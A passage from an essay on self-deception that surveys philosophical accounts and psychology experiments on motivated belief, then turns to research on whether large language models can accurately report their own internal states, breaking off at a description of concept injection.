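A deflationist can reply that Sid's mistake differs from an ordinary one, such as thinking that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it results from what he hopes and goes in a predictable direction. Krstić accepts that the false belief is therefore no accident, but argues that a predictable mistake is still a mistake. He has a point, since bathroom scales that always read two kilos light are predictably wrong, and we would not call them deceptive unless someone had made them that way for a reason. Nobody disputes that Sid's wish explains his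 error, but whether this makes it deception depends partly on how closely self-deception has to resemble deceiving others.

Krstić wants an account that covers both. In his article he gives three conditions for self-deception, and in his book he adds a fourth, about acting out of character. In the fuller version, a person deceives herself about some claim by behaving in a certain way if and only if:

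1. A desire, emotion or interest leads her to behave in that way, or the behaviour is part of a strategy, which may be unconscious.
2. In that context, the function of the behaviour is to mislead.
3. She is "not being herself", because she does not normally behave like this in such a context.
4. Partly because the behaviour has that function, she ends up misled about whether the claim is true.

Sid explains Roz's refusals away because he wants her to love him. He would have understood her at once if she had been refusing someone else, so he is not reasoning as he normally would. He ends up misled about her feelings, and according to Krstić, the function of explaining evidence away in such a case is to mislead. Even if Roz were playing hard to get, as Sid believes, Krstić would count him as self-deceived, because he would still be wrong about why he believed it and how well justified his belief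 was.

Krstić's account depends mainly on its condition about function. He follows a theory on which a thing's function is whatever natural selection, or some similar process, recently selected it for. He distinguishes a function from its further results, so that the heart's function is to beat and the circulation of the blood is a result. An intentional act can get its function from the agent's intention, so his account also allows for people who deceive themselves on purpose.

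To show that people can deceive without knowing it, Krstić describes women in Renaissance Venice who used belladonna extract to widen their pupils and look more beautiful. He cites research showing that people's pupils widen most when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating, and concludes that artificially widened pupils look attractive because they give a false impression of sexual interest. The women knew that the extract made them more attractive, but not that it did so by misleading people. On his view, they were deceiving their admirers without intending to. Nora might similarly know that an evening of reading calms her without knowing that it does so by misleading her about her health.

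Whether this is an example of deception depends on why wide pupils are attractive. If people simply find them pretty, as they might find blue eyes pretty, the women misled nobody. Either way, the example shows how someone could know the result of what she does without knowing how she brings it about.

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith also defines deception by function, but he starts from biology. Some female fireflies imitate the mating flash of another species and eat the males that respond. By the definition that Krstić quotes, this is deception because the male has a trait whose purpose is to represent something accurately, and the female has a trait whose purpose is to make his trait misrepresent it. To deceive herself in this sense, Nora would need a mechanism whose purpose was to make her misjudge her health, and her intentions would be irrelevant. Livingstone Smith also thinks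 that self-deception brings a benefit that explains why people engage in it. Krstić denies that it must, citing parents who deceive themselves into thinking that they are to blame for their child's death from leukaemia. He also suggests that a benefit can disappear. A fatally ill person's belief that she was not dying may once have made her last days easier, but now it may keep her from treatment that would save her life.

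### What looking away is for

Krstić concedes that turning away from something unpleasant need not have the function of misleading. This is a serious difficulty in Nora's case, because most of what she does is look away.

In his book, Krstić proposes comparing how a person reasons now with how she normally reasons, and asking whether she has departed from her habits because she wants something to be true. If Nora reads the worst reviews first when she buys a boiler but closes the worst pages when she looks up her symptoms, she has departed from her habits. Mele would instead compare the person with impartial people who have similar abilities and the same evidence. Krstić objects that those people may be wrong. For example, the doctors who rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's discovery that washing their hands prevented childbed fever would have concluded that he was deceiving himself.

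This is good evidence that a wish or a fear is affecting her reading, but weaker evidence about the function of what she does. Nora might also switch off the news when it shows pictures of a war, although she normally watches to the end. She would do this to spare herself distress, without coming to believe that the war was over.

The test also has an odd result in one of Krstić's own cases. Hanna usually reasons fallaciously about other people's behaviour, for example by jumping to conclusions. This time, her usual reasoning would lead her to conclude that her partner is having an affair. She badly wants that to be false, so she reasons properly and correctly concludes that her partner is faithful. Krstić counts her as self-deceived, because she is misled about how she would normally reason and why she has not done so. Most people would probably say that a wish had made her more careful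 than usual. If that is right, the fact that someone departs from their habits because of a wish is not enough to show that what they do has the function of misleading.

We could instead ask how looking away makes Nora feel better. Suppose she finds a page explaining that the serious diseases that cause tiredness are usually curable, which would offer her comfort without suggesting that she is well. If she closes it as quickly as the others, her calm probably depends on thinking that nothing is wrong. Closing pages would then calm her by making her more confident of this than she should be, and calm would result from it in the way that beauty resulted from using belladonna.

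That seems to be the right kind of evidence, but it causes trouble for Krstić's criticism of his rivals. Johnston thinks that self-deception comes from mental mechanisms that reduce anxiety. Krstić replies that misleading is not the function of these mechanisms, so when they mislead someone, it is a mistake. Yet if they reduce her anxiety by giving her a false belief, they work just as belladonna did. Either misleading is their function too, or it is unclear why misleading was the function of widening one's pupils. Krstić's account explains what would make Nora a self-deceiver, but we can't use it to determine whether she is one until he has a way of deciding such cases.

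### Blame without knowledge

Self-deceivers seem responsible for what they do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts explaining this among the attractions of intentionalism. If nobody deceives herself knowingly, we need another explanation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Edna, who may set out to investigate impartially whether Ed is innocent. Because she wants him to be innocent, she finds obscure evidence in his favour and overlooks more obvious evidence against him. She has tried to be fair, and it is hard to say what she should have done differently at the time.

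Lynch thinks that how much we can blame such a person depends on how her desire affects her. If it only makes favourable memories come to mind more easily, she is more like a victim. If she ends up deceived because of what she does and neglects to do, we can often hold her responsible. But if she doesn't notice what she is neglecting, we can blame her only for carelessness.

Carelessness can be serious. Suppose Nora's young daughter had the symptoms, and Nora kept putting off the child's scan while reading cheerful pages. We would blame Nora even if she sincerely thought she was looking into the matter properly, but we would blame her a good deal more if she knew she was only looking for comfort. If nobody deceived themselves knowingly, self-deceivers could still deserve blame, but never the particular blame we attach to deceiving someone knowingly, and friends who told a person she was lying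 to herself would always be exaggerating.

The accounts in this section show that much self-deception could happen without the self-deceiver knowing what she is doing, but they do not show that we lack this knowledge. Mele's conditions could apply to someone who knew about her bias, Lynch allows that awareness of the bias might not end the deception, and Krstić accepts that some people deceive themselves intentionally.

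A person can also be responsible for how she handles a weakness she knows she has. If Nora has learned over the years that she is too optimistic about her health, she could ask her sister to go through the pages with her, or agree in advance to accept the first appointment the clinic offers. She could be to blame for taking no such precaution, even if she noticed nothing wrong with her reading on any particular evening. A woman who had never been ill before and had no reason to distrust her judgement would be much less to blame.

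## Experiments on self-deception in people

Philosophers can stipulate what an imagined self-deceiver knows about herself, but psychologists have to find out what real people know. Since the 1970s, several have looked for people who know something and deny it at the same time. The earliest accepted the traditional model, so they looked for two conflicting beliefs, which is more than is needed to meet the knowledge requirement. But some of their results also bear on whether people know their own motives and tactics.

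### A voice on a tape

Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception*, set four conditions for self-deception. A self-deceiver must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it. To find people who met these conditions, they relied on people's dislike of hearing their own recorded voice. Sixty undergraduates listened to fragments of speech and said whose voice it was. The experimenters also measured their skin response, a change in how well the skin conducts electricity that comes with slight sweating.

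Some people failed to recognise their own voice, but their skin often responded as if they had. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people had identified the voice correctly at some level, and other measures suggested that they were unaware of their mistake. In a second experiment, another sixty undergraduates first experienced either success or failure. Those who had failed missed their own voice more often, while those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's voices. Gur and Sackeim took this as evidence that the mistakes were motivated, since people who have just failed may be less keen to be confronted with themselves.

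Mele objects that a bodily response is not a belief. The skin may react to a voice that the person has not recognised, even unconsciously, much as people flinch at a bang before they know what caused it. Two other psychologists, Douglas and Gibbins, found similar skin responses when people heard the voices of acquaintances. So even if the response did reveal a belief, it might only be that the voice was familiar, which could also be true of someone else's voice. Sackeim and Gur replied that their critics had made a logical error, and offered further evidence about motives. In response, *Voice recognition and self-deception* (1985) repeats that the data can be explained without self-deception.

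The effect of success and failure suggests that how people feel about themselves influences what they say they hear, but it can be explained without a hidden belief. Failure might make people more reluctant to say "that's me" about any voice, and success might make them readier to. People who had failed would then miss their own voice more often, and people who had succeeded would claim more voices that were not theirs. The two groups would have different thresholds for saying "that's me", as Sid had a different threshold when he was deciding whether Roz loved him.

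### Cold water and a healthy heart

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to keep a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told the students that people with a certain inborn heart condition die younger, and that exercise reveals the condition by changing how well a person tolerates cold. Some heard that a bad heart would make them tolerate the water for longer after exercise, and others heard the opposite. After a minute on an exercise bike, the students put their arms back in the water. Most lasted longer if they had been told that this indicated a healthy heart, and gave up sooner if they had been told the opposite, although neither could affect their hearts. Most also denied trying to change their result.

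Quattrone and Tversky adopted Gur and Sackeim's conditions. They argued that many of the deniers believed that they had not tried to shift their tolerance and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that these people tried, but sees no need to suppose that they believed they had. Their wish for a healthy heart, and their belief that a certain change would be a sign of one, could have led them to produce the change without believing at any level that they were doing so. The same wish could have led them to deny it. As Quattrone and Tversky suggested, most people think that they have no control over their pain threshold, so they can easily assume that any change was involuntary.

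Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, think a wish is not enough to explain this result, because the participants produced the evidence as well as interpreting it in a biased way. They think that whatever made participants keep their arms in the water for longer must have registered both how long they would naturally have lasted and how long they needed to last. This seems too strong. A runner who hears that the finish is round the next corner may find her legs hurt less, without any idea of when she would otherwise have stopped. Someone who hopes to find the water unbearable could likewise focus on the pain until it becomes unbearable.

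A significant minority did admit afterwards that they had tried to influence the test, and these people were pessimistic about their hearts. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe them as having tried to deceive themselves and failed. We would expect this from the dynamic paradox, since the tactic failed to reassure the people who knew they were using it. But the experimenters asked only after the second trial, so the pessimism could have led to the admission. Someone who had already decided that her heart was bad had no reason to defend a good result, and could more easily admit to cheating. The group was also small, with at most 18 people.

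*Effort denial in self-deception* reports a similar result from a later experiment with women. They changed how much pain they tolerated so as to get good news about the future quality of their skin, but their ratings of their own effort suggested the opposite. The paper proposes that people can see two possible causes of what they do, their own choice and something outside their control, and are unsure how much each contributed. A self-deceiver gives more weight to whichever cause suits her, so she does not need a hidden belief that she chose to hold out.

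If this is right, people should find it harder to deceive themselves when they have precise information about what they are doing. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this in four experiments in which people tracked a dot as fast as they could. The researchers told some participants that going fast was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. They found self-deception only when people received vague feedback about their performance, not when they received exact values. Nora might find it harder to think of her reading as ordinary research if her browser showed her each night that she had closed thirty pages and finished ten.

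### Guessing the sex of a Korean character

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec begin with an incident one of them saw at a gathering of doctoral students. A woman who had nothing to show for about six years' work announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend laughed and said she would never finish, and she threw a glass of sherry in his face. She may have believed what she said, or she may have known she was unlikely to finish and been unable to bear hearing it.

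Their model allows for both. It distinguishes a person's deep belief, which guides what she does and says but which she mostly cannot inspect, from the belief she states and the belief she experiences after hearing herself state it. One part of the mind chooses what to do, and another interprets the choice as an outsider would. Let θ be something she cares about but cannot observe directly, such as how healthy her heart is, and let θ₀ be its true value. The total value to her of doing x is then

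V(x) = u(x, θ₀) + λ Σ v(θ) p(θ | x).

The first term is the value of the act itself, which in the cold water is mostly pain. The second is the pleasure of good news, where v(θ) is how pleased she would be to learn that θ was the true value, p(θ | x) is how likely she thinks θ is after seeing herself do x, and λ is how much such news matters to her. If λ is large enough, she will put up with some pain for an encouraging sign.

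How encouraging the student finds the sign depends on whether she allows for her own motive. If she takes her acts at face value, she assumes that she was not looking for good news and believes whatever her behaviour suggests. If she is fully aware of the motive, she learns very little from announcing that she will finish, since she would have said so anyway. But she may go on saying it, because if she said that she would not finish, she would believe it.

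This is a kind of knowing self-deception that produces no false belief. Nora might realise that telling her friends she is fine is no evidence that she is, and still say it because saying "I might be ill" would frighten her. Like putting off the scan, saying she is fine would only help her avoid bad news.

To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec showed 85 Princeton students 100 Korean characters, none of which they could read, and asked whether each looked more male or more female. The right answer was whatever most people in an earlier group had said. The students then went through the same characters in a different order, guessing "male" or "female" before each one appeared and classifying it again once they saw it. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification, and learned nothing about their accuracy until the end. There was also a $40 prize, which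 went to the three people who classified best in one group and the three who guessed best in the other.

Suppose a student in the second group guesses "male" and then sees a character that looks plainly female to her. If she calls it female, she earns c, the value of a correct classification, but has to accept that her guess was wrong. If she calls it male, she gives up c. Even if she knows that she would have said "male" whatever appeared, and so learns nothing from her answer, she can still give her guess the even chance it started with. If a correct guess is worth a to her, that hope is worth λa/2. She will call the character male if λa/2 is greater than c, that is, if λ is greater than 2c/a. A bigger prize for guessing should therefore lead to more false classifications, although these don't help anyone win it.

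The researchers compared how often students changed their original classification towards their guess with how often they changed it away from their guess. If the students were just being inconsistent, both changes should have been about equally common.

| Share of all trials | $40 for classifying | $40 for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the classification to match the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
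| Changed the classification, and contradicted the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 14.8 points |

Participants' guesses influenced their classifications in both groups, and more so in the group that could win the prize by guessing well. The effect was statistically significant for 53 per cent of individuals in the first group and 73 per cent in the second.

The students' confidence afterwards is more relevant to self-knowledge. Their guesses were blind, so about half should have turned out right. The 20 students with a moderate bias confirmed 63 per cent of their guesses and became more confident after doing so. The 30 with a strong bias confirmed 76 per cent but did not become more confident after doing so, though they became slightly less confident when they contradicted a guess. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think that the moderate group did not notice its bias, while the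 other group must have realised that being right three times out of four was implausibly high for blind guesses. If so, the second group would have kept using a tactic that no longer convinced them, which is possible under the model.

The researchers inferred awareness from how often people confirmed their guesses rather than measuring it, but people may confirm guesses for other reasons. The strongly biased students confirmed theirs unusually quickly. The researchers read this as suppressing evidence, but giving the same answer twice is also the quickest way through a hundred characters. These students were the most accurate in the first round, at 66.2 per cent against 61.5 per cent for the unbiased, but lost that advantage in the second. The researchers attribute this loss to self-deception and take the pattern as proof that the students were not careless. The students might also have started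 keenly and got bored, although boredom would not explain why the prize for guessing made the bias stronger.

The students may also have known little in the first place, unlike the sherry-thrower, who had six years of evidence. They agreed with the answer key on only about 60 to 65 per cent of characters, so a student who called one female and later called it male may have had no firm view to suppress.

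### The answer key

In 2011 Zoë Chance and colleagues introduced a method that comes closer to Nora's case. They let some people see the answers while taking a test, which helped them do well, and then asked them to predict their scores on a second test without the answers. These people predicted scores that were too high, apparently because they had taken their first score as a sign of ability even though they had just seen the answer key.

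Other researchers have repeated this result several times. In *The Effect of Negative Feedback on Positive Beliefs in Self-Deception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), people who had found answer hints printed below the first test predicted higher scores on the second than people who had not, but scored no better. *The Influence of Self-Control and Social Status on Self-Deception* also reports that people with the hints predicted higher scores than they got.

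The overconfidence does not last if people keep taking honest tests. In *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015) found that it faded only when people repeatedly saw evidence of their true ability, and that seeing it did not make them less likely to deceive themselves the next time. In *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, the two groups' predictions differed for the second test but not detectably for the third.

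The main objection is that these people may only have made a mistake. A person who glances at an answer and thinks "I would have got that" may be showing ordinary hindsight bias, and she might make the same mistake about a stranger's score. Comparing people who have the answers with people who don't varies only the opportunity for self-deception. To show that a wish to be clever explains the predictions, researchers would have to vary the wish, as Mijović-Prelec and Prelec did with their prizes, while keeping access to the answers the same.

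Whatever caused the mistake, everyone in the answer group could see that the answers were on the page, so they almost certainly knew why a high score might mean little. They still allowed too little for the help, which in Bénabou and Tirole's memory model would be a value of χ below 1. But they may not have known how much they had relied on the answers, which is the part of their tactic they would have needed to know to correct for it.

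### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Trivers had argued earlier that liars give themselves away with shifty eyes and sweaty palms, and that they must do the extra work of keeping the truth in mind while pretending otherwise. People who believe their own falsehoods avoid both problems.

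This gives no support to the traditional model, although Trivers had accepted Gur and Sackeim's definition. Mele points out that a hidden belief in the truth would not make anyone a better liar, and might make her a worse one. If people's skin responses really did show that they unconsciously recognised their own voices, an unconscious belief could give a liar away too. The most convincing deceiver would be someone who had never believed the truth. She would also do better not to know her tactic, because knowing it might make her look just as shifty when someone asked how she had reached her view.

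McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, object that the proposal ignores how deceiving others can make it harder for a person to think well of herself, and whether she finds her own statements credible. They suggest that a self-deceiver's main audience is herself. If she convinces herself that she has some admirable quality, she can mislead other people about it without feeling guilty, but they treat this as a "collateral benefit". On this view, when Nora tells her friends she is fine, it matters more that she believes it than that her friends do.

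Later experiments provide only indirect support for von Hippel and Trivers. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* reports a series of experiments suggesting that self-deception does reduce mental effort, and attributes the reduction to impaired memory. This fits the idea that falsehoods the speaker believes take less effort than lies, but it does not show that listeners are more likely to believe such falsehoods.

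*The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* looked for bodily signs of lying by measuring people's skin conductance during a social task in which they could be truthful or deceptive about how well they had performed. According to PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception*, sweat gland activity was highest when people lied, lowest when they told the truth, and in between when they were uncertain how they had done. The researchers speculate that in these uncertain cases people may have been telling a kind of partial lie, or may have used the uncertainty to deceive themselves before deceiving someone else.

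A simpler explanation is that people find it stressful to make claims about something they are unsure of. If they were deceiving themselves, the self-deception did not completely hide the signs of deception, which it should have done if that is its purpose.

### Patients who deny that they are paralysed

Some people whose left side is paralysed after a stroke insist that they can move it, a condition called anosognosia. Porcher, in *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?*, recounts how the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran asked a patient named Esmerelda to point at him with her left hand. The hand did not move, and she said her shoulder was too sore from arthritis. Another patient, Mrs Dodds, said she could see her finger less than an inch from his face.

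Neil Levy argues that some of these patients are self-deceived and believe both that the limb is healthy and that it is not. Esmerelda's excuse sounds like something a self-deceiver would say. It is no stranger than Nora's excuse that she had to wait in for a parcel, except that anyone in the room could see Esmerelda's hand.

Ramachandran looked for hidden knowledge of paralysis by offering patients a choice between a one-handed task with a small prize and a two-handed task with a larger one. A patient who secretly knew that she was paralysed would have had a good reason to choose the one-handed task. Over 19 trials, the three patients nearly always chose the two-handed task. He concluded that they had no tacit knowledge of their paralysis, or at least could not use it to make this choice.

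On the other side, Levy cites experiments in which researchers ran cold or warm water into patients' ears. This stimulates the balance system and may arouse areas on the right side of the brain that normally detect when something is wrong. Some patients then acknowledge their paralysis for a while. Levy takes this as evidence that their brains had represented it all along. The evidence would be more convincing if a patient could also say how long she had been paralysed, because she could not work that out just by looking at her arm.

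But a brain can store information that the person does not believe. If the stored information affects neither what Esmerelda says nor which task she chooses, it does very little of what beliefs normally do. Porcher also doubts that conflicting evidence about what someone believes justifies attributing contradictory beliefs to her. Levy's own conditions require only that the patient believe or strongly suspect that the limb is impaired. A suspicion would not contradict her belief that it is healthy, and Mele already allows self-deceivers to have suspicions.

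It is also unclear whether these patients deceive themselves at all. The vast majority of cases follow damage to the right side of the brain, which is why the paralysis is usually on the left side of the body. People paralysed on the right have just as much reason to wish they were not, so the wish cannot be the whole explanation.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a more persuasive case, a man who seemed unaware of anything to his left after a stroke. Asked whether a target was present, he was slow to say no when there was none, as though he was still searching. When the target was on his left he also said no, but as quickly as he said yes to targets on his right. He had apparently noticed it and stopped looking. Mele's objection to the voice experiment is weaker here, because ending a search is something a person does, unlike sweating. But he was a single patient with brain damage, and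 he had nothing obvious to gain from missing a target.

### Which kinds of self-knowledge these experiments measured

Most of this work concerns what people believe and whether they can report it. The studies using voice recordings and those of paralysed patients are supposed to show that people have beliefs they do not know they have, but the evidence is not convincing.

Quattrone and Tversky came closest to measuring whether people know they are using a tactic, because they asked participants if they had tried to change their results. Most said no, and the women's ratings of their own effort are consistent with this. So people can adopt a tactic that produces good news and sincerely deny doing so. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec only inferred which participants knew they were using a tactic.

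The answer-key experiments measured how well people judged what their evidence supported. People judged it badly, even though the reason for doubt was printed on the page. None of the experiments measured whether people knew their motives. The researchers supplied the motive, which was the desire for a prize or a healthy heart, and checked whether it affected what people did. Evidence about whether people know their motives comes from earlier studies of how people explain their choices, such as Nisbett and Wilson's.

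Only two results bear on whether knowing about one's own tactic stops it from working. The people who admitted cheating in the cold-water experiment were not reassured, and the students who confirmed implausibly many guesses gained no confidence from it. Both results suggest that a tactic works less well on someone who knows about it, but the people who admitted cheating may have been gloomy before they admitted it, and it is only a guess that the students knew what they were doing. A better test would be to tell half the people in the cold-water experiment, just before the second trial, that most people shift their tolerance towards the good news without noticing. If some of them noticed themselves doing it and still believed afterwards that their hearts were healthy, they would have done something that is impossible according to the dynamic paradox.

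## Tests of whether AI models can report their own internal states

In the cold-water experiment, the researchers had to rely on the students' word about whether they had tried to change their results. People who study language models, which are programs trained to predict text, can check a model's reports about itself more directly. They can record the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text, and alter them to see whether its reports change.

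Researchers have good reason to test what language models report about themselves. A model could describe an inner life convincingly without any access to its own states, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing in which people often describe theirs. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, such as brainstorming and revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was almost certainly imitating the way people talk about writing.

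Even a true statement by a model about itself may be little evidence of introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model might correctly call itself a transformer-based language model (a transformer is the type of network it uses) simply because its developers trained it to. A language model has also read far more explanations of behaviour than any of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, so a plausible explanation from it is even weaker evidence of introspection than one from them.

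### Three standards

Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately lightweight definition of introspection, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. The model's account of how it wrote the poem doesn't meet this definition, because nothing suggests that its actual workings led it to mention those six steps. The definition doesn't require the model's access to its own states to be direct, or better than anyone else's, so it suits theories of self-knowledge like Carruthers's.

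Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too generous. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She reads it and correctly says she has a fever. Her fever helped to cause her report, but she hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues therefore count a model as introspecting only if it uses a process that gives more reliable information about its internal states than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The model could still count as introspecting if an outsider could match its reliability by using more computation, for example to analyze its activations.

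Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, by which they mean that the model could not have given the right answer from cues in its input alone. The second is second-order computation, by which they mean that the model has states that represent its other states. Merely using an internal state is not enough, because every computation in a language model does that. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses such a state, but nobody would say that it was introspecting. Singh and colleagues compare this with an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in the computer's memory. Some programs can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

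Accurate reports cannot show that a model meets this condition. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number became too large might be right every time without representing anything about the model's own processing. Singh and colleagues admit they have no direct test for the condition, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

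The right standard depends on what we want to know. The knowledge requirement can be met without privileged access, since Nora still knows her tactic if she learns of it from her browser history. The standard set by Song and colleagues is more useful for deciding whether it is worth asking a model about itself, because there is little point in asking if an outsider could find out just as easily.

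### Guessing the temperature

A model that guesses its own sampling temperature meets some of the standards but not others. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature is a setting that controls how predictable this choice is. If one word is r times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is r^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. So a word three times as likely as another at temperature 1 is nine times as likely at 0.5, but only about 1.7 times as likely at 2. The user chooses the temperature, and the model has no direct access to it.

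Comșa and Shanahan first asked an older model, Gemini Pro 1.0, to estimate its temperature setting. It usually denied having one. When they told it that it did and set the temperature low, it correctly answered that its temperature was fairly low, giving as its reason that its recent answers had been consistent and accurate. At a high temperature, it wrote rambling, ungrammatical prose and again denied having the setting. In a later version of the test, they asked for a short sentence about elephants and then a judgement of the temperature based on that sentence. They count a correct answer as introspection because the temperature affected the text and the text led to the answer.

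Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with two GPT models and two newer Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They prompted each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often after writing about the imaginary animals than about elephants.

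They then compared each model's judgements of its own sentences with those of the other models, which saw the same prompts and sentences. The models did no better than chance, and no better on their own sentences than on one another's. Each model was judging how eccentric the sentence was, which anyone could do. Such judgements fail the standard of Song and colleagues and the first condition of Singh and colleagues, because a model's own sentence is part of its input by the time it answers. A correct answer could still pass the lightweight test, but these models were so unreliable that passing it would mean very little.

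### Predicting one's own answers

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues compared a language model's predictions about itself with an outsider's, much as Morris and colleagues had done with people choosing homes. They trained one model to predict properties of its own answers, and trained a second model on the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

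This is evidence of privileged access, but Singh and colleagues point out, as Binder's team had, that the first model might have simulated itself. If asked whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel, it could work out the answer internally and check the first letter. Another model given only the question could not do this as well. But the first model would be reporting on its answer, which doesn't require any representation of how it reached that answer.

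For Singh and colleagues, self-simulation therefore fails the second condition. We would be less strict with a person. When Nora asks herself whether she would go for the scan if she had tomorrow off, she is simulating her own decision and could learn something important about herself. So a model that predicts itself by simulation may have a useful kind of self-knowledge, even if it has no separate self-monitoring mechanism.

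Binder's result came from models trained for the task. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald looked for the same advantage in models' knowledge of grammar and found none, in a study that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Agentic Large Language Models*. A model can show which sentences it treats as grammatical by answering a question about them or by assigning one sentence a higher probability than another. If models had privileged access to their own knowledge of grammar, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a similar model's, but they did not.

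### Labels that anyone could predict

Li Ji-An and colleagues asked a model to report on its activations more directly. They had it read sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and labelled each sentence by where the model's activations fell along a direction that separated ethical violations from innocent acts. They then showed the model some sentences with their labels and asked it to predict the labels of others. It often succeeded, and they concluded that it could monitor its own activations.

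But the model might just have noticed that the labels separated bad behaviour from good. To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before using them to find a direction in the activations. The new direction still described the model's internal state, but it no longer had anything to do with ethics. The model's predictions became hardly better than always guessing the more common label.

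Ji-An's team had also used labels based on the main ways in which the activations varied, rather than on a chosen ethical direction. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels using only the model's representations of the words before its first layer had processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the model.

Singh and colleagues found the same thing with a test closer to the question of whether someone knows what she believes. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models claims that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the models' activations favoured each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the models to predict which group each result fell into. Singh and colleagues' classifiers received only a pair of names from the sentence, such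 as "France" and "Rome", but did at least as well as the models in all four comparisons. In one, Gemma 3 27B was right 48 per cent of the time and the better classifier 57 per cent. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on how common the names were.

These controls show that privileged access isn't needed to explain the original results, but they don't show that models have no access to any of their states. The direction in the shuffled version was arbitrary, and a person who couldn't report the average activity of a random set of her neurons might still know that she was in pain.

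### Learning to say what one prefers

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with random weights for five attributes of things like refrigerators or holidays. The training data contained only choices, never the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each attribute mattered, the reports correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Before training, the models' reports were unrelated to the weights. The researchers asked for choices and reports in separate conversations, so the models could not work out the weights by rereading their choices.

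These figures are lower than the ones for people choosing homes, but much better than guessing. Further training on accurate reports raised them to about 0.75 for kinds of choices that this training had not covered. Singh and colleagues note that an outsider who watched the model make many choices could also estimate the weights, as the researchers did, so the model has an advantage only over someone who sees a single conversation. The model might also be recalling a fact about its preferences that it stored during training, as a woman may remember that she dislikes coriander without tasting any.

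Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, followed how models' reports of their internal states develop. In one of their examples, a model learns to choose washing machines for Gregor Samsa, giving weights to attributes such as noise and price. They trained Qwen3 models only on choices, and compared the weights each model reported with the weights they inferred from its choices.

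| Point in training of the largest model | How well its choices matched the preferences it was meant to learn | How well its reports matched its choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations. The model had learned most of the preferences long before it could report them. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never became good at reporting their preferences, and two of them tended to report the opposite of the truth. So a model's skill at a task doesn't show whether it can describe how it does the task.

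Atkinson and colleagues think that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them in layers early enough for its existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use them. They removed parts of the training layer by layer and found that the model that reported accurately depended on layers five or six earlier than the one that reported inaccurately. They also trained a medium-sized model that had reported poorly, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became markedly more accurate.

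They then built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured how much each model used the same parts for choosing and for reporting. On a scale where 1 means an exact match, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. This suggests that researchers may one day be able to tell whether to trust a model's report without already knowing whether it is true. So far, however, the difference has been shown only between averages, in models trained on one narrow task.

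Training a model directly to report an internal state can teach it to give correct reports that do not depend on that state. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes this happening with ordinary training. The problem went away when the researchers altered the state during training, so that a model could report correctly only if its reports depended on the state.

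### A thought put there by someone else

Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, tested models by altering their activations, using a technique called concept injection. He first found the pattern of activations that a concept produces. To do this, he gave a model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked what it noticed.

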